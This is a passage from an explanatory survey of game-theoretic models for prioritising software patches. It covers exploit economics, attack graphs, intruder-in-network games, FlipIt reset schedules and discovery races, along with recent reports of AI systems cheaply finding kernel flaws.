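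A new exploit adds revenue only from machines that the attacker's old ones never reached. If there are *M* of these machines, each earns *r* a month, owners patch at rate *μ* and the attacker discounts future income at rate *δ*, the exploit is worth *rM*/(*μ* + *δ*). For example, an exploit that adds 20,000 machines earning €0.50 a month each is worth about €67,000 if owners patch at a rate of 10% a month and the discount rate is 5% a month. A second exploit for the same version of the same program reaches the same machines, so *M* is zero and it adds nothing.

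Allodi and colleagues assume that the attacker keeps postponing the work for as long as the gain from delay is at least the revenue from one machine. The waiting time is then

*T* = (1/*δ*) ln(*C*/*r* − *δM*/(*μ* + *δ*)).

The wait grows with the cost of the exploit and shrinks with the revenue per machine and the number of new machines. Because the cost is inside a logarithm, a large change in cost has a moderate effect on the wait. If the exploit adds no machines, cutting its cost to a tenth shortens the wait by 2.3/*δ*, or 230 days at a discount rate *δ* of 1% a day.

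The model implies that mass attackers will use one exploit per software version, prefer flaws that are easy to exploit, and go more than 100 days between new exploits. To test this, Allodi and colleagues used data collected in 2013 from Symantec's security software on more than a million machines, covering up to three years of attacks on each. The "two million attack signatures" of the paper's title are 2,324,500 records, each describing a pair of attacks on similar machines and the time between them. The data contained 1,573 distinct signatures, which are the patterns the software uses to recognise attacks. The researchers dropped 112 of these because they matched more than one vulnerability.

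In every category of software, the most common pair of attacks was two on the same vulnerability. Even when the attacks were 1,000 days apart, about 20% of pairs used the same exploit. A machine was more likely to face a repeat of the old attack than an attack on a different vulnerability until about 800 days had passed.

A regression on the number of machines attacked also fits the predictions. After controlling for location and type of user, each extra year between the two attacks was associated with about 9% fewer machines. The number was about 37% lower when the second flaw was easy to exploit, which fits the idea that an exploit that takes less work needs fewer victims to be worthwhile, and 27% higher when the second flaw had a high impact. But the regression explains only about 13% of the variation in the number of machines, and the effect of time almost disappears without the controls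 for user characteristics. The counts of repeated exploits are stronger evidence.

Another possible explanation is that few people can write a reliable exploit, and those few are busy. Allodi and colleagues think this unlikely because many sellers compete in underground markets, but they cannot rule it out with their data.

In one exception to the one-exploit rule, attackers used two flaws in version 7 of Internet Explorer that were disclosed 98 days apart. The published exploit code for one was essentially the other's code rearranged, with different variable names, so the second exploit took almost no work to make.

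### Reused exploits in the two-flaw game

Because attackers can reuse exploits, a company has a reason to patch flaws with a known exploit more often than their severity suggests. Suppose the saboteur can reuse an exploit for A for free but would have to pay *k* for one that works on B. If the company patches A with probability *p*, attacking A yields 10(1 − *p*) and attacking B yields 6*p* − *k*, so the payoffs are equal when *p* = (10 + *k*)/16. If the saboteur can learn the odds, the company should patch A slightly less often than this, so that the saboteur keeps using the old exploit.

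| Cost of an exploit for B | Probability of patching A at the balance point | Company's loss just below it |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 2.50 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 3.13 |
| 0 | 0.625 | 3.75 |

When new exploits are expensive, the company can patch the flaw that attackers already use and leave the other unpatched, much as the KEV catalogue encourages. The advantage of doing this disappears as new exploits become cheaper.

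An outdated cost estimate is dangerous. If the company plans for a cost of 4 and patches A with probability 0.87, it expects to lose 1.30. If the cost has fallen to 3.5, the saboteur does better by attacking B, and the company's expected loss is 5.22.

### What exploits cost in 2026

OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November 2026, describes a system of AI agents that searches for flaws, tests whether they are exploitable and writes patches. In one run on the Linux kernel, the system confirmed 948 local privilege-escalation flaws, which let someone with limited access to a machine take full control of it. The run cost $1.2 million in API fees. According to Jiang and colleagues, the fees averaged $359 per working exploit for the development stage and $1,279 for the whole process. OpenAI presents both averages as upper bounds.

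These figures are imperfect values for *C* or *k* because they leave out the cost of building the system and are averages, while the game needs the cost for each flaw. An outside attacker would also need another exploit or a stolen password to get onto the machine. Kovacs (2026) reports in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* that the model is unreleased, so most attackers can't buy this run at the same price today.

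Cheaper and more widely available models are following quickly, at least for finding flaws. In *The falling cost of a hack*, the security company Xint tested publicly available AI models on a critical flaw in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. None found it in May 2026, but one found it in July for $43 and one in September for about $4. For exploitation, lucavauda's *Failure got cheap* cites Anthropic's April 2026 figure of under $2,000 and about a day for a working exploit chain against a known Linux kernel flaw.

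Ellis (2026) argues in *What Is a Bug Worth?* that on hardened targets, maintenance costs more over an exploit's life than discovery and development, because each round of patches can break it. This contradicts the work-averse model's assumption that maintenance is nearly free, though that model concerns ordinary machines whose owners patch slowly. For hardened targets, a cheap first exploit may reduce an attacker's total cost less than its price suggests, unless AI makes repairs cheaper too.

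In the two-flaw game, randomising does not deter the saboteur if an exploit costs less than 3.75. An exploit price of about 1.3 (treating dollars as euros) is far below that threshold.

At that price the saboteur may also buy both exploits. The company's best plan is to patch A with probability 0.87, just enough to make an exploit for A unprofitable, and use the remaining coverage on B. The company then loses about 5.2, only 13% less than if it always patched A. Cheap exploits can also change which patching rule works best when many organisations adopt it, as a later section explains.

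As the cost in the work-averse model approaches zero, the attacker becomes the one that many security standards assume, who may use any flaw at any time. The Internet Explorer pair is a small sign of this in real data.

Defenders gain from the same technology, since OpenAI's system also generated patches for all 948 flaws. But someone still has to test the patches and install them on every machine, and an unchanged patching budget now has to cover more flaws.

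### Planning with payoffs nobody knows

When a company cannot pin down a payoff, it can model its uncertainty in at least three ways, and each needs different information.

*Game theoretical modelling of network/cybersecurity* (Iqbal, Gunn and colleagues, 2019) explains that in a Bayesian game, chance picks a "state of nature" and the players assign probabilities to the possible states. A player may also receive a signal about the state, often called its type. For patching, the state could be the kind of attacker the company faces. Suppose it is either the saboteur, who gains 10 from A and 6 from B, or the thief, who gains 4 from A and 12 from B. Each attacker knows the company's odds.

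If the company patches A just over a quarter of the time, the thief attacks B and the company loses 1.5, while the saboteur attacks A and it loses 7.5. If it patches A with probability 0.625, it loses 3.75 to either. If the attacker is a saboteur with probability *s*, patching A a quarter of the time loses 1.5 + 6*s* on average, which is below 3.75 as long as *s* is less than 0.375. At *s* = 0.2 the company should patch A just over a quarter of the time, steering the thief to B, and expect to lose 2.7. The method needs a list of possible attackers, with payoffs and a probability for each. An attacker who isn't on the list gets a probability of zero, and Iqbal and colleagues warn that some of the largest security problems come from actions nobody can anticipate.

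A robust model replaces the probabilities with ranges and plans for the worst case within them. Suppose the company knows only that the thief values A at between 3 and 5 and B at between 10 and 14. The thief who is hardest to steer towards B values A at 5 and B at 10, and switches to B when the company patches A more than a third of the time. Patching A slightly more often than that limits the loss to about 2, compared with 1.5 if the company knew the thief's exact values. Steering is worthwhile as long as the highest possible value of A is less than five-thirds of the lowest possible value of B. Above that ratio, the zero-sum plan is better, with a loss of 3.75.

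The same reasoning works for the company's own losses. If A might cost anything from 5 to 20, the company plans for 20 and patches A with probability 0.77, which limits its average loss to 4.62. The weakness of robust plans is that somebody has to choose the range, and a very wide one makes the plan very cautious.

In adversarial risk analysis, which David Rios Insua, Jesus Rios and David Banks proposed in 2009, the defender models the attacker's decision problem instead of solving for an equilibrium. It puts probability distributions on whatever it doesn't know, which can include the attacker's payoffs and beliefs, and calculates how likely each attack is. It then chooses its best action given those probabilities.

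Suppose the saboteur cannot see the company's plan but has a belief about how often it patches A, and attacks A if that belief is below 0.625. If the company thinks the belief is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.3 and 0.9, it puts the chance of an attack on A at 54%. Its expected loss is then 2.75 if it patches A and 5.42 if it patches B, so it patches A. If the company instead thinks the belief is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1, because attackers expect everyone to patch by severity, the chance of an attack on A falls to 25%. Its expected loss is then 4.5 if it patches A and 2.5 if it patches B, so it patches B.

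The recommended patch has changed only because the company changed its guess about a guess. The losses are the same. The method also usually produces a pure strategy, since one action is normally best against a fixed forecast. A company that patches B because of that forecast will lose 10 if the saboteur attacks A.

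## Vulnerabilities linked in a network

The games so far have treated each flaw as a separate target. But in many break-ins, an intruder uses a flaw in one machine to get a foothold and then reaches another machine from there. An attack graph maps these steps. Each node is a machine or a level of access, and each link is an exploit that takes the attacker from one node to the next. The value of a patch then depends on which other links are open.

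### One flaw that two routes share

Suppose a company would lose €100,000 if a saboteur got into its customer database. The saboteur can start with flaw W on the web server or flaw L on a staff laptop, and from either machine exploit flaw F on the file server, which stores the database password. The other way in is flaw G on the remote-access gateway, which connects directly to the database.

| Flaw | CVSS score | Chance that an exploit works |
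|---|---|---|
| W, web server | 9.8 | 0.9 |
| L, staff laptop | 8.8 | 0.8 |
| G, gateway | 7.5 | 0.15 |
| F, file server | 6.5 | 0.5 |

A route works only if every step on it works, so the chances multiply. The route through W and F succeeds 45% of the time and costs the company 45 on average. The route through L and F costs 40, and the route through G costs 15. If the saboteur can see which flaws are open and takes the best route, the company's loss depends on its patches like this:

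| Patched | Best route left | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | W, then F | 45 |
| W | L, then F | 40 |
| L | W, then F | 45 |
| W and L | G | 15 |
| F | G | 15 |
| F and W | G | 15 |
| F and G | None | 0 |

Patching F saves 30 and patching W saves only 5, even though a severity ranking puts W first and F last. No single score can express the value of patching L, because it depends on what the company has already patched. Patching L saves nothing on its own, 25 if the company has already patched W, and nothing if it has already patched F.

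If the saboteur can't see the patches, the company's best strategy is to choose randomly between patching F and G. The two routes through F count as one target worth 45, so the company patches F with probability 45/60 = 0.75 and G otherwise, and loses 11.25 on average. It never patches W or L, because patching F blocks every route that either of those patches would block.

Suppose every exploit works, and let *k* be the smallest number of flaws whose repair would block every route. If the team patches *m* of those *k* flaws, chosen at random, it blocks any given route with probability at least *m*/*k*, because every route passes through at least one of them. The team cannot do better. Karl Menger proved in 1927 that such a network always contains *k* routes with no flaw in common, and a saboteur who picks one of those at random meets a patch with probability at most *m*/*k*. If the target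 is worth *v*, the expected loss is therefore *v*(1 − *m*/*k*). In the example, *k* is 2, since patching both F and G blocks every route.

Software can find both the most likely route and the smallest blocking set. Taking the negative logarithm of each exploit's chance of success turns multiplication into addition, so the most likely route becomes the shortest path. In this example, the path lengths are 0.80 for W and F, 0.92 for L and F, and 1.90 for G. *Study on the Application of Graph Theory Algorithms and Attack Graphs* uses CVSS scores as inputs, Dijkstra's algorithm to find the path and the Stoer-Wagner algorithm to find the set of patches. It applies them to a simplified SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system, the software that runs industrial plant remotely. The method assumes a fixed attacker, so it is not a game. The Stoer-Wagner algorithm finds the split with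 the lowest total weight between any two parts of the network, so a user has to check that it separates the attacker from the target.

### Time to compromise in a power grid

In *Risk mitigation in electric power systems*, Alshawish and de Meer (2019) measure risk by how long an attacker needs to reach a target. They start with the WannaCry malware of May 2017, which infected about 250,000 computers through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. They argue that security standards help to explain delays in patching, because under these standards operators should patch promptly but also test every patch thoroughly.

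Their estimate for one step of an attack uses the number of known flaws on the machine, how many of them are hard to exploit, and the attacker's skill *S*, which runs from 0.15 for a novice to 1 for an expert. It also uses the number of disclosed vulnerabilities (141,348) and of published exploits (3,859). The attacker is in one of three situations:

- A ready-made exploit fits one of the flaws. Breaking in takes one day on average for an expert.
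- None fits, but the attacker manages to write one. This takes 5.8 days per attempt on average.
- The attacker can do neither and has to find an unknown flaw, which takes 65 days, and then write an exploit for it.

The model divides the times in the first and last cases by *S*, so a novice takes nearly seven times as long as an expert. The time for the step is the average of the three times, weighted by their probabilities.

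An expert attacking a machine with six known flaws, at least one of them easy, has about a 15% chance of finding a published exploit that fits, which takes one day. Otherwise the expert writes an exploit, which takes 5.8 days, so the average is 0.15 × 1 + 0.85 × 5.8, or about five days. After the defender patches all six flaws, the expert in this model can still break in, but only by finding an unknown flaw, and the average rises to 71 days. Times add up along a route, so a route through three such machines takes the expert 15 days, or 81 days if the defender fully patches one of them. It doesn't matter which one the defender patches if there is only one route, but with several routes the best machine to patch is one that they all pass through.

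The times are random, so each pair of choices by the defender and the attacker gives a probability distribution instead of a single payoff. Alshawish and de Meer sort the times into ten risk levels, from level 10 (compromise within 14 days) to level 1 (more than 540 days). To compare two distributions they use a tail order. Distribution *X* is better than *Y* if, beyond some threshold *c*₀, *X* is never more likely than *Y* to exceed any given level:

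Pr(*X* > *c*) ≤ Pr(*Y* > *c*) for all *c* ≥ *c*₀.

With ten levels, this means comparing the chances of level 10 first, then the chances of level 9 if those are equal, and so on down. The rule is so cautious that it ranks a patch that leaves the risk at level 8 for certain above one that leaves a 1% chance of level 10 and a 99% chance of level 1. Operators who fear one catastrophic blackout may want that, but an ordinary company probably doesn't.

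The defender chooses a machine to patch and the attacker chooses an entry point. The game is zero-sum because the defender has no reliable information about what attackers want. If the equilibrium is mixed, a random draw picks the patch. After solving the game, the method puts the chosen patch at the top of the list, updates the network as if staff had installed it, and solves a smaller game with the remaining patches.

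The test case is a simplified network of an electricity provider, with eight groups of machines split between an office layer and a substation layer. Three groups face the internet, and the target is the substation controller. Alshawish and de Meer simulated 1,000 attacks for each pair of attacker and defender choices, with attackers who were 14% experts, 33% intermediates, 34% beginners and 19% novices. They assumed that patching a group repairs all its flaws. They did not run attacks on a live grid or a testbed, and the underlying data are confidential.

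Seven successive games produced the ranking. The first had a pure equilibrium, which was to patch the substation controller. This fits the arithmetic above, since every route ends there. Patching it cut the average risk level from 6.4 to 4.1 and the chance of a compromise within 90 days from 59% to 10%. (The paper's text puts this cut-off at level 6, or 150 days, but its other figures fit only 90.) Two later games had mixed equilibria, which left three possible orders out of the 40,320 for patching the eight groups.

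Alshawish and de Meer describe the three orders as having almost the same effect, which is true of average risk but not of the chance of a compromise within 90 days. After three patches, that chance is 3.74% under one order and 0.17% under the other two. The worse order comes up with probability 0.375. Its second draw picked a group of office machines that outsiders can't reach directly, which delayed the patch for an internet-facing group until fifth place. Each game covers only the next patch, so it doesn't account for how two equally good patches can lead to unequal positions later. A team using this method should compare the complete orders before choosing one, instead of leaving the choice to the draw.

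There are two other reasons for caution. The attacker in the model picks an entry point, but the payoff pools the times for every route from that point, so it describes an attacker who wanders rather than one who takes the fastest route. From the fifth game on, only about one simulated compromise in a thousand happens within 90 days, so under a tail order a few random draws may decide how the last patches rank. The paper does not compare its ranking with a ranking by severity.

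### PatchRank and SmartPatch

Two methods for industrial control systems come from Geeta Yadav's doctoral work at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi. Her thesis, *Techniques for Enhanced Vulnerability Management for Industrial Internet of Things* (Geeta, 2022, listed under her first name only), mainly covers attacks that cross several machines to reach a critical one.

PatchRank is a simultaneous game between one attacker and one defender on a map of a SCADA system. The map follows the viable system model, the management theorist Stafford Beer's account of the functions an organisation needs to survive. *Critical Infrastructure Cyber-security Risk Management* had already built a game on this model, with pure equilibria. In PatchRank, the players first choose among subsystems, such as a controller that runs machinery, the central server or the operators' screens. A mixed Nash equilibrium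 over these choices ranks the subsystems, and another game ranks the vulnerabilities to patch. A vulnerability's rank therefore depends on its location as well as its CVSS score. Geeta compares this order with a CVSS order on one small model system. The two orders differ, but the comparison does not show which stops more attacks.

SmartPatch extends this to repeated games with several attackers and several defenders, because patching is never finished. Each side has limited resources and assigns probabilities to its possible strategies. The payoffs depend on what an exploit costs and earns the attacker, what a defence costs, and how much harm a successful attack does. The model adjusts them for four features of the plant:

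- functional dependencies, meaning which subsystems need which others to work
- the layout of the network
- the properties of each vulnerability, including its age
- dependencies between patches, since some patches require others first

Geeta also solves separate games for attackers who start outside the network and attackers already inside it.

The Residual Impact Score measures how much impact the discovered vulnerabilities can still have on the system after each round of patching. Geeta used it to compare SmartPatch with a CVSS ranking and two earlier methods, SecureRank and VulCon. The comparison used a chain of SCADA systems in the IEEE 5-bus system, a small standard power-grid model with five connection points. SmartPatch had the lowest score after every round. Yadav, Paul and colleagues report the same result in the journal version, *SmartPatch*.

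The test used a modelled grid, and the researchers who designed SmartPatch also designed the score. If the score counts the same dependencies that SmartPatch uses, a CVSS ranking, which leaves them out, was bound to do worse. A fairer test would measure something that neither method optimises, such as how many simulated intruders reach the controllers.

### An intruder who is already inside

A patch on the shared file server protects the database only if the saboteur has not already got past the server. *Game-theoretic APT defense* (Rass, König and colleagues, 2023) describes a game, Cut-the-Rope, in which an intruder is already hidden somewhere in the network and working towards a target. The defender checks one machine at a time, anywhere except the target. A check might clear out malware or change passwords, and it sends an intruder whose route passes through that machine back to an earlier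 point. It has no effect on an intruder who is already beyond the machine or on another route.

The defender does not know where the intruder is, so the model places an imaginary copy at every possible starting point, all equally likely. Each copy moves a random number of steps before the next check. If the average is *λ* steps, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of *n* steps as *f*(*n*) = *λ*ⁿe^(−*λ*)/*n*!. For a copy that is *d* steps from the target on an uncut route,

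chance of reaching the target = *f*(*d*) / (*f*(0) + *f*(1) + … + *f*(*d*)).

The game is zero-sum, and the payoff is the chance that a copy reaches the target before the next check.

Suppose three machines lie in a row before the target, *λ* is 1, and a check stops an intruder who is on the checked machine. With no check, an intruder reaches the target with probability 1/2 from one step away, 1/5 from two steps away, and 1/16 from three steps away, which averages 25%.

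| Machine checked | Chance that the intruder reaches the target |
|---|---|
| The entry machine, three steps away | 23% |
| The middle machine | 17% |
| The machine next to the target | 0 |

Guarding the entrance hardly helps, because the intruder is probably past it. The formula somewhat underestimates the intruder's chances, though. It gives an intruder one step from the target a 50% chance of reaching it, but such an intruder takes at least one step 63% of the time.

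Rass and colleagues prove that the best plan is to guard the smallest set of machines that cuts every route, and that the best place to check on any single route is the one nearest the target. When several routes end separately, the defender has to choose at random among several places to check. In an example with a firewall, a file server and a database server, a defender who may check only five of the nodes should split the checks between two of them, 55% to 45%. The intruder still has a 12.4% chance of reaching the database in each round. If that chance were the same and independent in every round, the intruder would succeed within ten rounds about 73% of the time. Through the same example, Rass and colleagues found an error in the program behind the original 2019 paper, which had included three routes that used links missing from the graph. Fixing the error changed which attack routes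 looked most likely, but not the main advice about where to check.

The main experiment simulates attacks on two industrial robots. The attack graph for MARA, a modular robotic arm, has 11 nodes, ten links, one entry point and two targets. The graph for MiR100, a robot that carries goods around a site, has 16 nodes, 24 links, four entry points and four targets, and includes the difficulty of each exploit. Both graphs come from professional security assessments of the real products, but the attacks and checks were only simulated. Besides the Poisson version, Rass and colleagues tried a defender who checks at random times and an attacker who may fail at any step. In the last case, if the exploits succeed with probabilities *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on, the attacker takes exactly *n* steps with probability *q*₁*q*₂…*q*ₙ(1 − *q*ₙ₊₁).

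Rass and colleagues compared the equilibrium with a defender who checks every machine equally often against an attacker who takes the shortest or easiest route. The equilibrium did much better in every set-up. More frequent checks lowered the intruder's chances but barely changed where the defender should check, so a team with only a rough idea of the attacker's speed can still use the advice. When the defender could check only a random 75% of the nodes, as if some flaws were unknown, both plans did worse by a similar amount. But checking everywhere equally often is a weak baseline. A rule of thumb such as "check the machines next to the target" would have come close to the equilibrium on the robotic arm, as Rass and colleagues more or less concede when they call that result quite evident.

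In Cut-the-Rope, a check has only a temporary effect, so the model, like the patrol games, fits monitoring better than a patching backlog. For permanent repairs, Rass and colleagues suggest updating the graph and solving the game again. The model is meant for attackers who need to reach the target only once, like the saboteurs behind the Stuxnet worm, not those who profit from staying inside for months. *Cybersecurity AI* (2026) restates the model as background to an AI system that guides both attack and defence.

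### When the defender sees part of the attack

Most security teams have some evidence, such as alarms from monitoring software, so they know more than the defender in Cut-the-Rope but less than everything. This evidence can change which action is best. Suppose the company from the first example thinks there is a 10% chance that an intruder already holds the file server. If so, patching F comes too late and the company loses the full 100. If not, patching F leaves an average loss of 15, through the gateway. The team could instead rebuild the file server and change its passwords, which would remove any intruder but leave F open, for a loss of 45 either way.

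Patching F loses 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 15 = 23.5, so it is the better choice. Suppose an alarm then goes off, which happens 60% of the time when an intruder is on the file server and 5% of the time when there is none. By Bayes' rule, the chance of an intruder rises from 10% to 0.06/(0.06 + 0.045), or 57%. Patching F would now lose about 64, so the team should rebuild the server first. Rebuilding first becomes the better choice when the chance of an intruder passes 35%.

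The attacker can anticipate the defender's behaviour and adapt, for instance by moving in ways that seldom trigger alarms. A partially observable stochastic game models both sides as players who anticipate each other. The state of the network changes with the players' choices and with chance, and neither player sees it fully, so each acts on a belief that it updates over time. In *CyGATE* (2025), the attacker uses its beliefs to choose exploits. The defender keeps a belief about how far the attacker has got, and ranks machines first and then the vulnerabilities on them. Both players also use news of active attack campaigns, which a language model extracts from threat reports. *CyGATE* reports better protection than ranking vulnerabilities independently, for example by CVSS score alone. Both players are simulated, so the result depends on how closely the attacker resembles a real one.

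### Network rankings without an equilibrium

*VulRG* (2025) also models a network, but without a game between attacker and defender. It combines exploit records, CVSS and EPSS with graphs of how components depend on each other, and adds up the risk for each component, each machine and the whole system.

Plaka, Asplund and Nadjm-Tehrani, in *Attacker-Defender perspectives for Dynamic Patch Prioritisation in EV Charging Networks*, simulate an attacker who spreads from an entry point to neighbouring machines, preferring those with many connections and then those with high EPSS scores. The attacker follows a fixed rule and does not respond to the defender's plan. Each patch gets a priority equal to half the risk it removes minus half its cost, where the cost reflects the size of the patch, the effort of installing it and the impact of the flaw. Serious flaws have a higher cost because their patches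 need more testing, which works against patching them early.

The method then multiplies the priorities by the machine's centrality, the share of shortest paths between other machines that run through it. In the example with the customer database, counting only the company's five machines, the file server has a centrality of 5/6 and the database 1/2. The web server, the laptop and the gateway have zero. The method is right to favour the file server, but it gives no weight to the gateway, which provides the only route around the file server.

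Plaka and colleagues tested the method on a simulated charging network, using 46 real vulnerabilities in charging equipment. The new version removed more risk than three alternatives from nine of the 12 entry points, in one case 94% against 80% for the next best. From the other three, it did worse than its predecessor. But they measured the new version's results on a scale that weights machines by centrality, and the alternatives' results on one that doesn't. The weighted scale tends to favour a method that concentrates on central machines, so the gap is weak evidence of which ranking is better. A more useful finding may be that their automated search found official fixes for 33 of 45 flaws, when a manual search had found 13 patches.

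### How the number of plans grows

A network with ten layers of three machines, where each machine connects to every machine in the next layer, has 87 links and 59,049 routes from the entrance to the target. With twelve layers, it would have over half a million routes. The number of possible patch orders also grows quickly, from 40,320 for eight patches to about 21 trillion for 16. In a network of 20 machines, a defender who wants to track every set of machines that an intruder might hold needs about a million probabilities.

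The models get round this in several ways:

- **Grouping.** Alshawish and de Meer treat machines with similar connections and patch levels as one node, and model machines instead of individual flaws. *Cybersecurity in Robotics* (2021) suggests similar grouping for Cut-the-Rope.
- **Dropping routes.** The same text mentions keeping only the most promising routes, on the assumption that attackers avoid needless steps.
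- **Covering the links.** Rass and colleagues propose a set of routes that includes every known exploit at least once. In the ten-layer network, nine routes are enough.
- **One patch at a time.** Alshawish and de Meer's chain replaces the 40,320 orders with seven small games.

Each of these can leave out the attacker's best option. Nine routes that use every exploit once may not include the combination of exploits most likely to succeed, which would make the defender's estimated loss too low. A safer approach is to add the attacker's routes one at a time, as the method for large backlogs does with patch sets. If every exploit works and only one target matters, the defender doesn't need to list the routes, because standard algorithms can quickly find the smallest blocking set from the links alone, even in a network of thousands of machines.

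## When to patch: races between discovery, exploit and repair

The defender in the earlier games knows its flaws and has to choose which to patch. Often, though, nobody has found the flaw yet, and the damage depends on who finds it first and how long the other side takes to catch up.

### Searching for flaws before the attacker does

Baiardi (2006), in *Vulnerabilities, Attacks and Equilibrium in Information Infrastructures*, models the race to find flaws as a zero-sum game. A system has several kinds of component, each with one undiscovered flaw, and each side assigns a fixed number of people to search them. An attacker who finds a flaw uses it at once, and a defender who finds it patches it at once. The defender's loss is proportional to the attacker's lead, the time between the two discoveries.

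If each of *k* defenders has a probability *p* of finding the flaw in any week, they need about 1/(*pk*) weeks on average. For *j* attackers with probability *s*, the figure is about 1/(*sj*). If the attackers are faster on average, the defender loses

*v* × (1/(*pk*) − 1/(*sj*)),

where *v* is the damage per week, which grows with the number of machines running the component. If the defenders are faster, the loss is zero.

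Suppose that a company and an attacker each have four searchers, and each searcher has a 5% chance per week of finding a given flaw. The company loses 10 for each week of the attacker's lead on the shop software and 6 for each week on the database software. If both sides put two people on each program, each side takes ten weeks on average to find each flaw, and the formula gives a loss of zero. If the attacker moves all four people to the shop software, it finds that flaw in five weeks on average while the company still takes ten, and the company loses 50.

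Baiardi shows that the defender can be sure of avoiding a loss only if it can match the attacker's whole team on every component at once, which here takes eight people. When both sides are equally skilled, the defender of a system with *n* kinds of component needs a team *n* times the size of the attacker's. In one of Baiardi's examples, the attacker has 30 searchers and three components to choose from, so the defender would need a team of 90 to match it everywhere but has 45.

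Most of those 90 would in effect be idle, because the attacker can only be in one place. This seems to favour randomising, but Baiardi considers only fixed assignments. A company that chose its assignment at random would need fewer people to reach a given average loss, as in the two-flaw game, but it could no longer be sure of winning every race.

The loss formula also understates the defender's expected loss, because it compares average discovery times. With four people on each side searching the shop software, the averages are equal and the formula gives zero. But the attacker still finds the flaw first half the time, and the company then needs another five weeks on average to find it, so the attacker's expected lead is 2.5 weeks and the expected loss is 25. Baiardi suggests avoiding this problem by using the probability that the defender finds the flaw first as the payoff.

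The model implies that outside researchers who publish vulnerabilities in software whose code anyone can inspect help the defender if it installs the resulting patches promptly. If it ignores the patches, the published findings help the attacker, and the defender would have to hire enough people to outpace the outside researchers as well as the attacker.

### FlipIt

Baiardi's attacker loses access as soon as the defender finds the flaw, but in many intrusions the defender doesn't know that anyone has got in. Marten van Dijk, Ari Juels, Alina Oprea and Ronald Rivest designed the game FlipIt for this situation after intruders broke into the security company RSA. Two players compete for one resource, such as a server or a secret key, and a player's score rises steadily while they control it. Either player can take control at any moment, but each move lowers that player's score, and neither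 sees the other's moves as they happen. Each player has to decide how often to move.

*Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* (Zhang, Zheng and Shroff, 2015) extends the game to many machines. It limits the defender's total resets per day and the number of machines the attacker can work on at once. The defender never learns whether a machine is compromised, while the attacker sees every reset. Resets work instantly, but attacks take time.

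Against an attacker who treats every reset alike, the defender should reset each machine at regular intervals. If an attack takes three days and starts as soon as the attacker sees a reset, resets five days apart keep the machine safe for three days out of every five, or six out of ten. If the gaps alternate between one day and nine, the machine is safe for one day and then for three, or four days out of ten. Resetting after a short gap is wasteful because the machine is still safe.

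A regular reset schedule reveals little here because the attacker sees each reset anyway, though it would be a mistake in patching games where the attacker has to guess. Zhang and colleagues show that the attacker's best reply to regular resets is to attack immediately after a reset or skip that interval altogether. Waiting a few days only shortens the attacker's time in control. If the defender varies the gaps so that each depends on the one before, the attacker can use the last gap to judge whether the next attack will be worthwhile.

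### How often to reset, and which machines

Suppose that control of a server is worth €1,000 a day to the attacker and losing it costs the company the same. An attack takes four days and costs €2,000, and a reset costs €1,000. If the company resets every *X* days, an attack earns 1,000(*X* − 4) − 2,000, which is positive only if *X* is more than six. While attacks continue, the company prefers to reset more often than every six days, but once they stop, it prefers not to reset at all. In equilibrium it resets every six days and the attacker attacks after one reset in four. The company then spends €167 a day on resets and loses €83 a day from losing control of the server, a total of €250 a day.

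If the company can commit to a six-day schedule, an attacker gains nothing by attacking, and the cost falls to €167. Strictly, the gap has to be slightly under six days, because at exactly six the attacker is indifferent. The tram operator had the same advantage from moving first.

With several machines and a limited number of resets, the company should compare what one more reset on each machine is worth. If the attacker attacks after a share *p* of resets, the machine is worth *r* a day, an attack takes α days and a reset costs *C*, the value is

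*p* × *r* × α − *C*.

The value of a reset depends on the machine's value multiplied by the time an attack takes. Resetting a valuable server does little good if an intruder can retake it within an hour, because each reset protects it for no longer than that. In equilibrium, one more reset would be worth the same on every machine the company resets. Machines where it would be worth less get no resets, and the attacker holds them permanently. Similarly, the attacker first attacks the machines with the highest profit per day of work.

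Zhang and colleagues sort the equilibria into six types. The defender either uses all its resets or has some left. In each case, the attacker either has nothing more to gain from the defended machines, runs out of capacity, or attacks after every reset. If attack times are fixed, at least one equilibrium always exists, but there can be several, some better for the defender than others.

In an example from Zhang and colleagues, two machines are each worth 1 a day. An attack takes two days on the first machine and one day on the second, and the defender can reset one machine every three days. In one equilibrium, the defender resets each machine every six days, and its total cost is 1.02 a day. In others, it gives up the second machine and spends every reset on the first, and its total cost is between 1.13 and 1.17 a day. A defender could get stuck in one of these worse equilibria. Zhang and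 colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a nearly optimal plan for a defender who commits first.

Like patrols, these resets are a better model of temporary measures, such as changing passwords and keys or rebuilding servers from a clean copy, than of patching. *Games of Timing for Security in Dynamic Environments* (Johnson, Laszka and Grossklags, 2015) makes the related objection that a FlipIt attack always costs the same and always succeeds, whereas a real attacker can act only after finding a vulnerability.

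### Exploit now or wait

Johnson and colleagues propose a game in which attackers find flaws at a rate *V* that changes over the life of a product. An attacker who finds one can use it immediately or keep it until the defence is weaker, at the risk that somebody else finds and repairs it first. Such repairs happen at a constant rate λ. The defender spends *d* on protection at each moment, and an exploit used at that moment does damage *R*/*d*.

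If attackers never wait, the defender minimises *d* + *VR*/*d*, which gives *d* = √(*VR*). An attacker who waits for a time *a* keeps the flaw with probability e^(−λ*a*), so waiting pays only if spending falls by a larger proportion than that. Since spending follows the square root of *V*, attackers have no reason to wait as long as

*V*(*t* + *a*)/*V*(*t*) ≥ e^(−2λ*a*)

for every time *t* and every wait *a*. For example, if outsiders repair 2% of these flaws a week, an attacker who waits ten weeks has an 18% chance of losing the flaw. Waiting pays only if the defender's spending falls by more than 18% in that time, which would require the discovery rate to fall by more than 33%.

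Ordinary software rarely changes that fast, but support for a product can end on a fixed date. Microsoft announced in July 2011 that it would stop supporting Windows XP in April 2014, and security professionals expected attackers to hold the flaws they found until support ended. The model supports that expectation when protection drops steeply and other people are unlikely to find the same flaw.

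### Vendors and the firms that install their patches

The defender's role is often split between two organisations. In a 2008 model by Cavusoglu, Cavusoglu and Zhang, which Jiang and colleagues cite, a vendor decides when to release patches and a firm decides when to install them. The model's central question is when sharing costs can align the two decisions.

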